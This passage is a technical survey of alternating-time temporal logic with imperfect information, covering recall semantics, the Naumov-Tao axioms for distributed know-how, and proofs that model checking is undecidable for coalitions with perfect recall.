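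A coalition that pools its members' information knows what it can do. In ATL_iR^D, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is equivalent to D_A⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, because the same strategy must work from every history that no member can rule out.

### Why "eventually" does not unfold

Under perfect information, a coalition can eventually achieve φ exactly when φ is true now or the coalition can move to a state from which it can eventually achieve φ:

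⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ

The standard model-checking algorithm for ATL relies on this law when it works backwards from the goal states. Under imperfect information, the law fails even for a single agent, because the agent may not be able to tell when it has achieved its goal.

Suppose a bell in a distant room rings exactly once, either at step 0 or at step 1. Agent a cannot hear it and never finds out which of the two runs is actual. The goal p is that the bell is ringing.

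| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run r | ringing | silent | silent |
| Run r′ | silent | ringing | silent |

At step 0 of r′, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is true even if the agent does nothing, because the bell rings at step 0 or later on both runs. According to the law, the bell must then be ringing now, or the agent must be able to make ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p true at the next step. The bell is not ringing at step 0 of r′. At step 1, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is false because the agent still cannot rule out r, where the bell has already rung and will never ring again. Both conditions fail, so the law does not hold at step 0 of r′.

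The converse also fails. At step 1 of r′, the bell is ringing, so the right side of the law is true. But ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is false, since the agent has no strategy that would make the bell ring at that step or later in r. Under imperfect information, a goal can be true even when the agent has no strategy that it knows will achieve it.

Part of the law still holds for a single agent with perfect recall. If the agent can move to a point from which it can eventually achieve φ, it can eventually achieve φ now, because it can combine the first move and the later strategy into a single strategy. Jamroga notes that this fails for memoryless agents. The first move and the later strategy may require different actions in two states that look the same to such an agent.

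The corresponding law for "always" fails for a different reason. Its right side requires φ to be true now only in the actual state, but ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ requires this in every situation the coalition cannot rule out.

Dima and colleagues note that if every state has finitely many successors, an agent with a successful strategy will eventually be able to tell that it must have achieved its goal. In the example, this happens at step 1. But an algorithm cannot just wait for this moment, because the goal may already have become false again on some runs. It has to record which of the indistinguishable histories have already reached the goal. Jamroga considers the failure of these laws one of the main reasons why algorithms for agents with imperfect information are so hard to design.

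### Memory in nested goals

Some goals are themselves about abilities. In robot football, for example, robot a may need to pass the ball to robot b so that b can then score. This requires one coalition operator inside another: ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(b has the ball ∧ ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F goal). In the standard semantics of ATL with perfect recall, strategies depend on histories, but the truth of a formula depends only on the current state. Evaluating the inner operator therefore starts a new history, and the agents lose everything they observed before.

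Bulling and colleagues show the effect in a simplified shell game. A shuffler puts a ball under the left or right shell while a guesser watches. Once the shuffler closes the shells, the two possible states look the same to the guesser, who then picks a shell.

At the start of the game, the guesser has a winning strategy, which is to remember where the ball went. Yet in the standard semantics, the shuffler also has a strategy to ensure that the guesser eventually has no winning strategy (⟨⟨shuffler⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win). The shuffler only has to close the shells. The inner formula is then evaluated as if the game had just begun with closed shells, so the guesser no longer remembers seeing the ball.

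This feature of ATL comes from older temporal logics, which assume that a program's future depends only on its current state. That assumption may suit the program but not the mental state of an agent with memory, and it could lead to wrong conclusions in practice. Bulling and colleagues give the example of an election in which a voter should always be able to prevent a coercer from having a strategy to punish disobedient votes. If the evaluation omits the coercer's earlier observations, an unsafe election may seem safe.

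Bulling and colleagues study a solution called *truly perfect recall*, which evaluates every formula at a position on a path and keeps the earlier part of the path available. A nested strategy must then work from every history that looks the same as the whole history so far, instead of every state that looks the same as the current one. In the shell game, the guesser still remembers where the ball is when the shells close, so the shuffler no longer has a strategy to remove the guesser's ability. The logics of Dima and colleagues and Belardinelli and colleagues also evaluate formulas on histories.

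The two semantics agree under perfect information, because agents always see the current state and so have nothing useful to remember. They also agree for objective ability, a result that Bulling and colleagues call surprising. One explanation is that objective ability only concerns outcomes that continue the actual history. These outcomes all share the same past, so remembering it does not help an agent tell them apart. The two semantics differ for agents that have to know which strategy works, whether the group's knowledge is mutual, distributed or common.

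Neither semantics is more expressive than the other. Suppose an agent starts in one of two states that look different and moves to one of two later states that require different actions. In one model the later states also look different, and in another they look the same. Some formula distinguishes these models under the standard semantics, because in the second the agent forgets where it started and no longer knows what to do, but no formula distinguishes them under truly perfect recall. The reverse holds for another pair of models, which differ only in whether an agent can tell two starting states apart.

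*ATL∗ With Truly Perfect Recall*, a shorter paper by Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, shows that all formulas valid in the standard semantics remain valid under truly perfect recall, and that some others become valid. The paper's example is the principle that if an agent can keep p true forever, there is a possible next step after which it still can. This principle fails in the standard semantics if the agent needs information it forgets after the first step.

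The principle also requires an agent to remember its own actions, but the histories in this semantics contain only states. An agent may therefore choose the action that keeps p true and afterwards not know which action it chose. Bulling and colleagues regard this as a purely technical issue, because a modeller can record actions in the states.

Truly perfect recall also makes model checking harder in the cases where it is decidable at all.

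### When two systems offer the same abilities

The choice of semantics also affects when two systems count as equivalent. As with distributed knowledge, one can look for a bisimulation with the *Hennessy-Milner property*, meaning that two systems are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same formulas. Belardinelli and colleagues investigated this property for separate information, common knowledge and objective ability, using histories and synchronous perfect recall.

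A bisimulation for a coalition A has to match strategies as well as histories. It applies the two conditions of an ordinary bisimulation to histories and the members of A. It also requires that, for every uniform strategy of A in one system, A has a uniform strategy in the other whose possible next steps all correspond to possible next steps of the first strategy.

A coalition member must act in the same way after all histories that look the same to it. Its choice of action therefore restricts what the other members can usefully do after each of those histories. The other members must also act in the same way after histories that look the same to them, so the restriction spreads to further histories. The third condition therefore cannot treat each history separately, and the definition matches strategies for the whole set of histories linked in this way.

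If two histories are bisimilar in this sense, they satisfy the same formulas about A under all three semantics. The converse is true only for the common-knowledge semantics, and the proof requires a "yesterday" operator in the language. (Belardinelli and colleagues believe that the full language of ATL\* may not need this operator.)

The counterexample for the other two semantics consists of two systems, each with four connected states from which two agents want to reach a goal in one step. In the first system, one joint action works in all four states. In the second, no uniform strategy does, but each state has a strategy that works there and in every state that either agent confuses with it. Separate information requires only this, so the two systems satisfy the same formulas about these agents under separate information, and also under objective ability, although they are not bisimilar.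 The common-knowledge semantics distinguishes them because it requires one strategy for all four states.

The proof uses a game between a spoiler and a duplicator, like the one for distributed knowledge, but with two players on each side. One player on each side chooses the coalition's strategies and sees only which set of connected histories the game has reached, because with more information this player could choose strategies that were not uniform. The other player sees everything and chooses individual histories. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that one of the two sides can always force a win, which is often not the case in games with imperfect information. If it is the spoiler's side, its winning strategy yields a formula that is true in one system and false in the other.

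Belardinelli and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of finite systems, whether they are bisimilar in this sense, so this exact match does not provide a practical test of equivalence.

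## Laws that link pooled knowledge, memory and knowing how

Some statements about knowledge and ability are true in every system, so there is no need to check them in each one. Naumov and Tao axiomatise such laws for coalitions that pool their information and remember everything they have seen and done. Their language has two operators. The formula K_Cφ means that coalition C has distributed knowledge of φ (written D_Cφ so far), and H_Cφ means that C knows how to make φ true at the next step.

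At each step, every agent casts a private vote, and the votes together determine which states can come next. Agents have synchronous perfect recall and remember their own votes. H_Cφ is true at a history h if the members of C have a single combination of votes that makes φ true at the next step, however the other agents vote, from every history that C cannot distinguish from h. H_C is therefore the one-step coalition operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X under pooled information.

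### A remembered action and a majority vote

Naumov and Tao's first example has one agent, a, and six states. The agent cannot tell w0 from w0′, w1 from w1′, or w2 from w2′, and p is true only in w2. Voting 1 in either w0 or w0′ leads to w1. To reach w2, the agent must vote 0 in w1 but 1 in w1′.

| History | History that a cannot rule out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (w1) | (w1′) | a does not know how to achieve p |
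| (w0, 1, w1) | (w0′, 1, w1) | a knows how to achieve p |
| (w1, 0, w2) | (w1′, 0, w2′) | a does not know p |
| (w0, 1, w1, 0, w2) | (w0′, 1, w1, 0, w2) | a knows p |

The current state is w1 in both of the first two rows. If the system started there, the agent knows that some vote leads to w2, but not which one. If the system started a step earlier and the agent remembers voting 1, it can rule out w1′ and knows that it should vote 0. At the history (w0), H_aH_a p is true because the agent knows how to reach a point where it will know how to achieve p, but H_a p is false because w2 is two steps away.

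In the second example, three agents vote 0 or 1 and the majority decides. In w0, a majority for 1 leads to a state where p is true. In w1 and w2, reaching such a state takes a majority for 0. Agent a cannot tell w0 from w1, and agent b cannot tell w0 from w2, so neither knows which way to vote. Neither has a majority alone. Together they can rule out w1 and w2, and their two votes form a majority, so H_{a,b}p is true at (w0).

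Agents a and b need to pool their information when they vote. The third agent may vote against them, so both must vote 1 in w0 and 0 in w1. This would be impossible if a relied only on its own observations, because it would then have to vote the same way in both cases.

### The axioms

K_C obeys the usual laws for distributed knowledge, S5 and monotonicity. The other five axioms concern know-how:

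- Strategic positive introspection: H_Cφ → K_CH_Cφ.
- Cooperation: H_C(φ → ψ) → (H_Dφ → H_{C∪D}ψ), if C and D have no members in common.
- Empty coalition: K_∅φ → H_∅φ.
- Perfect recall: H_Dφ → H_DK_Cφ, if C is not empty and contains every member of D.
- Unachievability of falsehood: ¬H_C⊥, where ⊥ is a formula that is always false.

There are also rules for deriving ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and for deriving K_Cφ and H_Cφ from any theorem φ.

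Introspection holds because the same votes must work from every history that C cannot rule out, which is also why the corresponding law holds in ATL_iR^D.

The negative version, ¬H_Cφ → K_C¬H_Cφ, follows from the other axioms by a proof based on a suggestion by Natasha Alechina. Suppose C does not know how to achieve φ. Only truths can be known, so C does not know that it knows how, and by negative introspection it knows that it does not know this. C also knows that if it did know how, it would know that it did. C therefore knows that it does not know how.

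For cooperation, suppose C has votes that guarantee φ → ψ, and D has votes that guarantee φ. The combined coalition can rule out everything that either could alone, so both sets of votes still work. No agent belongs to both coalitions, so nobody has to vote in two ways at once. After the vote, φ → ψ and φ are both true, so ψ is true. This could fail if the coalitions overlapped. For example, an agent that can open the left door by voting 0 and the right door by voting 1 cannot open both in one step.

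Cooperation also implies that adding members to a coalition C never reduces its know-how. The new members trivially know how to achieve φ → φ, so if C knows how to achieve φ, the enlarged coalition does too.

For Naumov and Tao, the empty coalition cannot distinguish any two histories, even ones of different lengths, so K_∅φ means that φ is true at every history of the system. If K_∅φ holds, φ is also true after the next step, however everyone votes.

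The last axiom depends on the assumption that every combination of votes in a system leads to at least one next state. Without it, a coalition might have votes that lead to no next state, and any formula, even ⊥, would then trivially be true in all next states.

### Perfect recall in one axiom

The perfect recall axiom means that if D knows how to achieve φ, it can do so in a way that leaves any larger coalition C knowing φ afterwards. Here is the proof:

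1. Suppose H_Dφ is true at h, and let s be votes by D that guarantee φ. Suppose D casts these votes at a history h₁ that it cannot tell from h, and call the resulting longer history h₁⁺.
2. Let g⁺ be any history that C cannot tell from h₁⁺. If φ is true at every such g⁺, then C knows φ at h₁⁺.
3. C has at least one member, and that member knows how many steps have passed. So g⁺ is as long as h₁⁺ and has a last step. Let g be g⁺ without that step.
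4. The members of C remember their earlier observations and votes, so C cannot tell g from h₁. They also remember their latest votes, so they voted the same way in the last step of both histories.
5. Every member of D belongs to C, so D cannot tell g from h₁, or from h. D cast the votes s in the last step of g⁺. These votes guarantee φ from every history that D cannot tell from h, so φ is true at g⁺.

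Step 4 fails if agents forget their votes. Suppose an agent can turn a light in another room on by voting 1 or off by voting 0, but can never see the light. Let p mean that the light is on. The agent knows how to achieve p, and if it remembers voting 1, it also knows afterwards that p is true. If it forgets its vote, it cannot rule out that it voted 0, so it does not know how to achieve K_a p.

Step 3 fails if C is empty, because the empty coalition cannot tell h₁⁺ from a history that contains only a starting state and so has no last step. Suppose p is true in every state the system can move into, but false in one starting state that it can never enter later. Then H_∅p is true, because p will be true at the next step whatever anyone does. But K_∅p is false everywhere, because it requires p to be true at every history, including the one that contains only that starting state. So H_∅K_∅p is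 false.

This exception depends on how the logic treats the empty coalition. In *Reducing Validity in Epistemic ATL to Validity in Epistemic CTL*, Guelev (2013) studies a logic in which even the empty coalition can tell histories of different lengths apart. The perfect recall law then holds for that coalition too, but the empty coalition axiom fails, because a statement can be true of all histories of length 0 and false one step later.

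C must contain D because votes are private. In the light example, an agent who can see neither the light nor the first agent's vote learns nothing. When D has members, assuming the axiom for C = D is enough, because a larger coalition knows everything a smaller one knows. The general form adds only the case in which D is empty. In that case, if φ will be true at the next step whatever anyone does, every non-empty coalition will know φ then.

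### Why the completeness proof builds histories

An axiom system is *sound* if every formula it proves is valid, which here means true at every history of every system. It is *complete* if it proves every valid formula. Naumov and Tao show that their axiom system is both. To prove completeness, they take any formula the axioms do not prove and construct a system with a history where that formula is false.

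The construction uses maximal consistent sets of formulas. Such a set is consistent, but adding any other formula would make it inconsistent, so it describes a situation completely. The states of the new system form a tree, with one of these descriptions at each node. Each link between two nodes is labelled with a coalition whose members cannot tell the two nodes apart. There is only one path between any two nodes, so if every member of a coalition C confuses them, every label on that path includes all of C. The relation for C is therefore exactly the intersection of its members' relations.

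The votes in this system are formulas. If D knows how to achieve ψ and all its members vote for ψ, then ψ is true in the next state.

The aim is for a formula to be true at a history exactly when it belongs to the description at the end of that history. If the description at the end of h does not contain K_Cφ, there must be another history that C cannot distinguish from h and at whose end φ is false. A suitable final state would be enough for agents without memory, but for agents with perfect recall, that state also needs a past with as many steps as h and the same observations and votes by the members of C.

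Naumov and Tao construct this past backwards. Suppose the last step of h leads from w1 to w2, and C cannot tell w2 from a state w3 where φ is false. They look for a state w4 that C cannot tell from w1, and from which the same votes by C can lead to w3. This would fail if some part D of C voted for a formula ψ that it knows how to achieve, but ψ were false in w3. The perfect recall axiom rules this out, because C would know ψ in w2, so ψ would also be true in w3. In the new step, the agents outside C all vote for ⊥, which no coalition can achieve, so their votes do not restrict the next state. Repeating this for each earlier step of h produces the whole history.

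The resulting system is infinite. Naumov and Tao believe a finite one would also work but do not prove it. If they are right, validity is decidable, because an algorithm could search for a proof and for a finite counterexample in parallel.

### Goals that take more than one step

In ATL with pooled information, the perfect recall law is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ↔ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X D_Aφ. Guelev points out that a similar law holds for "always", ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ ↔ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G D_Aφ. If a strategy keeps φ true at every step, a coalition that remembers its observations and actions knows at every step that φ is true.

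No such law holds for "eventually". In the example of the bell that rings at step 0 or step 1, the agent can be sure that the bell rings at some point but never knows that the bell is ringing now.

In *An Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Perfect Recall and Past*, Dima, Enea and Guelev (2011) proposed axioms for the pooled logic with added operators for the past. They proved completeness for a fragment that, as Guelev describes it, includes "next" and "always" but allows "eventually" only in the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F D_Aφ. So every goal in the fragment is equivalent to one that the coalition knows it has achieved when it achieves it.

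The past operators make this restriction less severe. Although the agent never knows that the bell is ringing, it knows from step 1 onwards that the bell *has rung*. More generally, one can replace the goal "eventually φ" with "eventually A knows that φ has been true at some point since the strategy began".

This replacement works if there are finitely many initial states and every state has finitely many successors. A successful strategy then has a deadline by which every outcome has reached the goal. Without a deadline, some outcomes would still be short of the goal after any number of steps, and finite branching would then imply an infinite outcome that never reached it. Once the deadline has passed, a coalition with a clock knows that it has succeeded. With infinite branching there may be no deadline. Suppose the first step sets the bell to ring after an arbitrarily large but finite number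 of further steps. The bell is certain to ring, but an agent that cannot hear it can never be sure that it has rung.

For systems with finite branching, Dima, Enea and Guelev give axioms that define the remaining operators within the fragment. They also give a complete axiom system for a "flat" subset that includes these operators directly. In temporal logic, "flat" usually means that nesting is limited. Dima and Guelev's earlier system, in *Model-checking strategic ability and knowledge of the past of communicating coalitions*, similarly used knowledge of the past so that its model-checking algorithm could treat every goal as a goal about knowledge.

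Such goals also restore the unfolding law that fails for "eventually" under imperfect information:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F D_Aφ ↔ D_Aφ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩F D_Aφ

The coalition can always tell whether it has reached a goal of this kind. If it has not, it can take one step, pool its new observations and continue. Guelev (2013) uses a version of this law for "until" to translate a fragment without "always" into CTL with distributed knowledge.

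The translation also has to eliminate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X, so Guelev first adds a record of the latest actions to each state. A can then make φ true at the next step exactly when its members have some combination of actions for which A has distributed knowledge that φ is true in every next state whose record shows those actions. This expresses one-step know-how as distributed knowledge about the effects of actions. Validity was already known to be decidable for this fragment, but only by an algorithm too slow to use. The translation makes it possible to use existing automated proof methods for CTL.

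In all these logics, a coalition operator inside a goal cancels the strategies chosen outside it. For example, ⟨⟨server⟩⟩G⟨⟨client⟩⟩F access requires the client to be able to get access even if the server stops cooperating. Laroussinie and Markey extend ATL with strategy contexts, which keep the server's strategy in force. The formula then means that the server can act so that the client can always get access.

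### Distributed know-how over many steps

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, study plans with any number of steps and allow a group to do more than its members can jointly do. Three examples illustrate the kinds of action they have in mind:

- Two people can move a heavy couch around a corner, although neither can do it alone. The model treats this as a single action of the pair, which does not break down into independent individual actions.
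- One mathematician knows how to prove a lemma, and another knows how to prove a theorem from it. Together they know how to prove the theorem, by using their individual actions in turn.
- A patient has two illnesses, and each of two doctors can treat one. If the treatments do not interfere, the doctors can cure both by acting at the same time. The possible outcomes of the joint action are those that are possible for both treatments.

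A group can use its own irreducible actions and all actions of its subgroups. It can also combine actions of subgroups that share no members. Suppose agent 1 can do a or b, agent 2 can do c, and only the pair can do d. The pair then has six options: a, b, c, d, a with c, and b with c. Agents outside the group do not affect the result, unlike in a vote.

A variant of the medical example shows that pooled knowledge matters as well. The patient has two illnesses, and each doctor is sure about a different one but unsure about the other. The right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient has both, so neither doctor alone knows how to cure either illness. Together they know that the patient has both, so they know how to cure them.

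In Liu and Wang's logic, Kh_Gφ means that group G has a plan that is certain to end and leaves G knowing φ. The plan chooses actions according to what G can tell about the current state, so it cannot use memories of earlier states. In Naumov and Tao's one-agent system, an agent with perfect recall that starts in w0 can reach w2 in two steps and know that p is true. But under Liu and Wang's definition, the agent never knows how to achieve p, because w2 always looks the same as w2′, where p is false.

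The table compares the laws for the two kinds of know-how.

| Law | One step, with memory (H) | Many steps, without memory (Kh) |
|---|---|---|
| If a group knows how to achieve φ, it knows that it knows how | yes | yes |
| A larger group knows how to achieve everything a smaller one does | yes | yes |
| If a group knows how to achieve φ, it knows how to achieve knowledge of φ | yes, unless the group is empty | yes |
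| If a group knows φ, it knows how to achieve φ | only if the group is empty | yes |
| If a group knows how to reach a point where it knows how to achieve φ, it already knows how to achieve φ | no | yes |
| Two groups with no members in common can combine what they know how to achieve | yes | no |
| No group knows how to achieve a contradiction | yes | yes |

The third law follows from the agents' memory in the logic with H, but it is part of the definition of Kh, because a plan may end only where the group knows φ.

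The fourth law holds for Kh because doing nothing counts as a plan. It can fail for H, because a step always takes place and may make φ false.

The fifth law fails for H at (w0) in the one-agent system, where H_aH_a p is true but H_a p is false. For Kh, one can join the two plans, but Liu and Wang must prove this carefully because both plans may pass through states that look the same to the group and prescribe different actions there. A group without memory cannot tell which stage it has reached, so a careless combination could loop forever. The proof works because a plan that reaches one state must work from every state that looks the same to the group, so the group can follow the later plan from any point where the two conflict.

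The principle that groups can combine their know-how fails for Kh for two reasons. The groups' plans may take different numbers of steps, so one group's result may no longer hold when the other finishes. Their actions may also be incompatible, as when one group opens a door while the other closes it. Distributed know-how can be more or less than the sum of what the subgroups know how to do.

Liu and Wang prove that their axioms are complete, using a tree of descriptions like Naumov and Tao's. In the systems they construct, separate subgroups can never combine their actions, and groups rely on their irreducible actions instead. Otherwise, one agent's action for φ and another's for ψ could together achieve "φ and ψ" even where, according to the description, the pair does not know how to achieve it. They leave open whether validity in their logic is decidable.

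## Why separate memories make model checking undecidable

Alur and colleagues stated in their paper on ATL that model checking is undecidable for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall, but cited only a personal communication. Dima and Ţiplea published the first formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). They turn any Turing machine into a three-agent game in which the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok ("agents 1 and 2 can keep ok true forever") holds exactly when the machine never halts.

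A Turing machine has a tape of cells, unlimited to the right, and a head that is always on one cell and in one of finitely many states. An instruction specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol the head writes, which state it enters and whether it moves one cell left or right. The machine halts if it has no instruction for the current state and symbol, or if the head would move off the left end of the tape. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts when started on a blank tape. An algorithm for model checking ATL_iR could decide this by checking the formula in the corresponding game, so no such algorithm exists.

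### A tape spread over branches

The game has finitely many states, so a single state cannot record a tape of unlimited length. Instead, each run of the game represents one piece of the tape: the left border, a cell or a separator between two cells. Agent 3 chooses the piece. At the start, it can choose the border or move to state g₁. In g₁ it can create a blank cell or move to state g₂, and in g₂ it can create a separator or return to g₁. To create the tenth cell, agent 3 passes through g₁ ten times.

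In the tree of all possible runs, each piece of the tape has its own branch. A level of the tree consists of the states of all branches at a given step, and from step 3 onwards, every second level represents the machine's whole tape. Agents 1 and 2 have to keep ok true on every branch, so their strategy must work for the entire tape even though each run involves only one piece of it.

Agent 1 sees only whether the game is in g₁, and agent 2 sees only whether it is in g₂.

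| Branch | Steps at which agent 1 sees g₁ | Steps at which agent 2 sees g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left border | none | none |
| Cell 1 | 1 | none |
| Separator 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cell 2 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| Separator 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Cell 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 |

Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the separator to its right. Agent 2 cannot tell a separator from the cell to its right, or the left border from cell 1. Together, these two indistinguishability relations link all the pieces of the tape in order, with the links alternating between the agents.

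### One move to the right

In most states, agents 1 and 2 must both idle, but a few states require one of them to do something else. Uniformity then forces that agent to do the same on the neighbouring branch. Any forbidden combination of actions leads to an error state, the only state where ok is false.

Suppose the machine starts in state q0, and its instruction for q0 and a blank cell is to write the symbol a, enter q1 and move right. The game has an action r that represents going from q0 to q1 and moving right.

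1. At step 2, the border branch requires agent 2 to play an action called "start". Cell 1 looks the same to agent 2, so it also plays "start" there, which puts the head on cell 1 in state q0.
2. At step 3, cell 1 requires agent 1 to play r. The cell then contains a, and the head is gone. Separator 1 looks the same to agent 1, so it also plays r there, and the separator stores r.
3. At step 4, separator 1 requires agent 2 to play r, which empties the separator. Cell 2 looks the same to agent 2, so it also plays r there, and the head appears on cell 2 in state q1.

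| Step | Cell 1 | Separator 1 | Cell 2 | Separator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | blank | still in g₂ | still in g₂ | still in g₂ |
| 3 | blank, head in q0 | empty | still in g₁ | still in g₁ |
| 4 | a | stores r | blank | still in g₂ |
| 5 | a | empty | blank, head in q1 | empty |

The tape at step 3 is the machine's initial tape, and the tape at step 5 is the result of its first move. Later moves finish at steps 7, 9 and so on. The tape gains a cell every two steps, so the head never runs out of room on the right. For a left move, the agents swap roles. Agent 2 plays the instruction in the head's cell and in the separator to its left, and agent 1 then carries the instruction to the next cell on the left.

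The agents cannot create an extra head without causing an error. Agent 2 can put a head on cell 2 by playing r there, but it must then also play r in separator 1, where r is allowed only if the separator already stores it. Agent 1 can make the separator store r only by also playing r in cell 1, which is allowed only if the head is there in state q0 and the machine has such an instruction. The agents can therefore avoid an error only by simulating the machine correctly.

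If the machine reaches a state and symbol for which it has no instruction, every action in the head's cell leads to an error. If an instruction would move the head left from cell 1, agent 2 must play it in that cell and therefore also on the border branch, where it is forbidden. So if the machine halts, agents 1 and 2 cannot keep ok true.

The agents can do this if the machine never halts. Each agent counts the steps and the signals it has seen, works out what the machine would be doing at that point, and acts accordingly. Dima and Ţiplea note that these strategies are *primitive recursive*, meaning a program can compute them using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. The problem would therefore remain undecidable even if the agents had to use computable strategies.

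The proof is written for objective ability, but Dima and Ţiplea point out that the construction also works if the coalition has to know which strategy succeeds. If everyone knows the starting state, the coalition has only one history to consider at the start. The separate-information and common-knowledge semantics then impose the same condition on this formula, so model checking is undecidable under both.

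### What the proof depends on

The two members of the coalition must have different observations. If they pool their observations, the coalition can distinguish each branch from the others as soon as they separate, so an action on one branch no longer forces the same action on another. Agents 1 and 2 can then play "start" on the border at step 2 and idle everywhere else. No head appears, so the formula is true for every machine, whether or not it halts. This shows only that this game no longer simulates the machine. Proving that no other game could simulate it requires an algorithm for the pooled case.

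A coalition with one member has only one indistinguishability relation. For agent 1, this relation links each cell only to the separator on its right, so nothing that happens in cell 1 can force an action in cell 2. In general, the subset construction can track everything a single player needs to know. Reif's *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984) shows that finding the winner of the hardest two-player games with private information is complete for doubly exponential time in the memory needed to store one position. The number of positions can be exponential in that memory, so the time is only singly exponential in the number of positions.

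Adding members to a team makes no difference if they all see the same things. Reif and Peterson (1981) show in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* that one player can replace all team members who have the same view, without changing who wins.

Undecidability also requires a goal with no time limit. For any number n, an algorithm can check whether agents 1 and 2 can keep ok true for n steps, because only finitely many strategies differ within those steps. Suppose it checks n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the machine halts, the algorithm eventually reaches an n for which every strategy fails, which shows that the formula is false. If the machine never halts, the formula is true, but this algorithm runs forever without establishing that.

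Finally, the agents need memory, because once a branch has left g₁ and g₂, they cannot tell from their observations which piece of the tape they are on. Agent 2 must idle at the start of the game and play "start" at step 2 on the border branch, although its observation is the same both times. Without memory it cannot do both, so the formula would be false for every machine.

### How much memory makes the problem undecidable

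Without memory, an agent has only finitely many strategies, because it chooses one action for each possible observation. Model checking is then complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine that answers NP questions in a single step. *I Would If I Could* (2026) outlines the algorithm:

1. Start with the innermost coalition operators, whose goals contain no other coalition operators.
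2. Guess a uniform strategy for the coalition. It fits in polynomial space.
3. Delete all transitions that this strategy never uses.
4. Check with an ordinary CTL algorithm that every remaining path satisfies the goal.
5. Treat the result as a new proposition and continue with the next operator.

The number of guesses grows linearly with the size of the formula. Guessing and checking one strategy is an NP problem, but a formula can also deny that a coalition has a strategy, so the algorithm needs a yes-or-no answer before it can evaluate the surrounding formula. According to *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023), even simple instances are NP-hard. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) adds that the problem is hard in practice, partly because the simple backwards algorithm for perfect information does not work.

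Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, studies agents between the extremes of no memory and perfect recall. Each agent has a memory that can take k different values, and it decides what to store. More memory can let an agent achieve more. In one of Vester's games, an agent must wait for k rounds and then go, but its observation stays the same after the first round. It can do this with k memory values but not with k − 1.

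If the number k of memory values per coalition member is fixed in advance, model checking stays in the same complexity class as for memoryless agents. The algorithm guesses a strategy with k memory values for each member and adds the current memory values to the state of the system. For a system with n states and a coalition of r members, this gives at most n · kʳ combined states. For example, 100 states and two members with three memory values each give at most 900. Reif and Peterson had already given an algorithm for a related restriction, under which players can use only the last m positions of the game.

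If each agent may use any finite amount of memory, the problem is undecidable again. The table shows Vester's summary of the complexity results. Each decidable case is complete for the class listed.

| Memory | ATL, perfect information | ATL, imperfect information | ATL\*, perfect information | ATL\*, imperfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | polynomial time | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE | PSPACE |
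| At most k values | polynomial time | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Any finite amount | polynomial time | undecidable | 2EXPTIME | undecidable |
| Unlimited | polynomial time | undecidable | 2EXPTIME | undecidable |

Vester's proof for finite memory uses another game with three players. Players 1 and 2 each wait for a signal and must then recite the tape and head position of a Turing machine, symbol by symbol. Player 3 decides when to signal player 1, and signals player 2 either at the same time or one round later. Neither player learns when the other received the signal. The rules are:

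- If both receive the signal after round 1, both must recite the machine's initial configuration (its tape, state and head position).
- If both receive it at the same time in a later round, they must recite the same configuration.
- If player 2 receives it one round later, player 2 must recite the configuration that follows player 1's.

Player 1 must recite the initial configuration if the signal arrives after round 1. If player 2 receives the signal after round 2, player 1 may have received it a round earlier, so player 2 must recite the second configuration. If player 1 receives it after round 2, player 2 may have received it at the same time, so player 1 must recite the second configuration too. By induction, a player who receives the signal after round v must recite the v-th configuration.

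With unlimited memory, the players can always do this. With k memory values, a player can recite at most k different configurations, because it receives no new information after the signal. Finite memory is therefore enough exactly when the machine eventually repeats a configuration, and no algorithm can decide whether it does. A search that tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on will find finite-memory strategies if they exist, but will never end if they don't. The game also shows that some coalitions can win only with unlimited memory.

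### Strategies based on common knowledge

A coalition can be restricted to strategies that depend only on its members' common knowledge, which might be expected to make the problem easier. Each member must then act the same way after any two histories connected by a chain of the members' indistinguishability relations. This is stricter than the common-knowledge semantics discussed earlier, where members still act on their own observations. One attraction of such strategies is that they reveal nothing private. If Alice inspects the record of Bob's actions to check that he followed the plan, she learns nothing new about what he observed, because she could already predict all his actions.

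Any strategy of this kind is also a strategy on separate information, so the restriction leaves the coalition with fewer options. But model checking is still undecidable for agents with synchronous perfect recall. The proof adapts the earlier one for temporal logic with common knowledge. It uses a system in which agents 1 and 2 have only one action each, so they have only one possible strategy. There, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G φ means that the two agents have common knowledge that φ will always be true.

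In this construction, a single run lists a whole configuration from left to right, one cell per step, whereas Dima and Ţiplea's game spreads a configuration over many branches and the machine runs as time passes. Other runs each represent a move of the machine, marking the cells where the head was and where it is going. Agent 1 cannot tell a configuration from the move that starts there, and agent 2 cannot tell a move from the configuration it leads to. Each move therefore adds two links to the chain, and a chain connects the initial configuration to a halting one exactly when the machine halts. The length of the runs limits how much tape the machine can use, but the system contains runs of every length.

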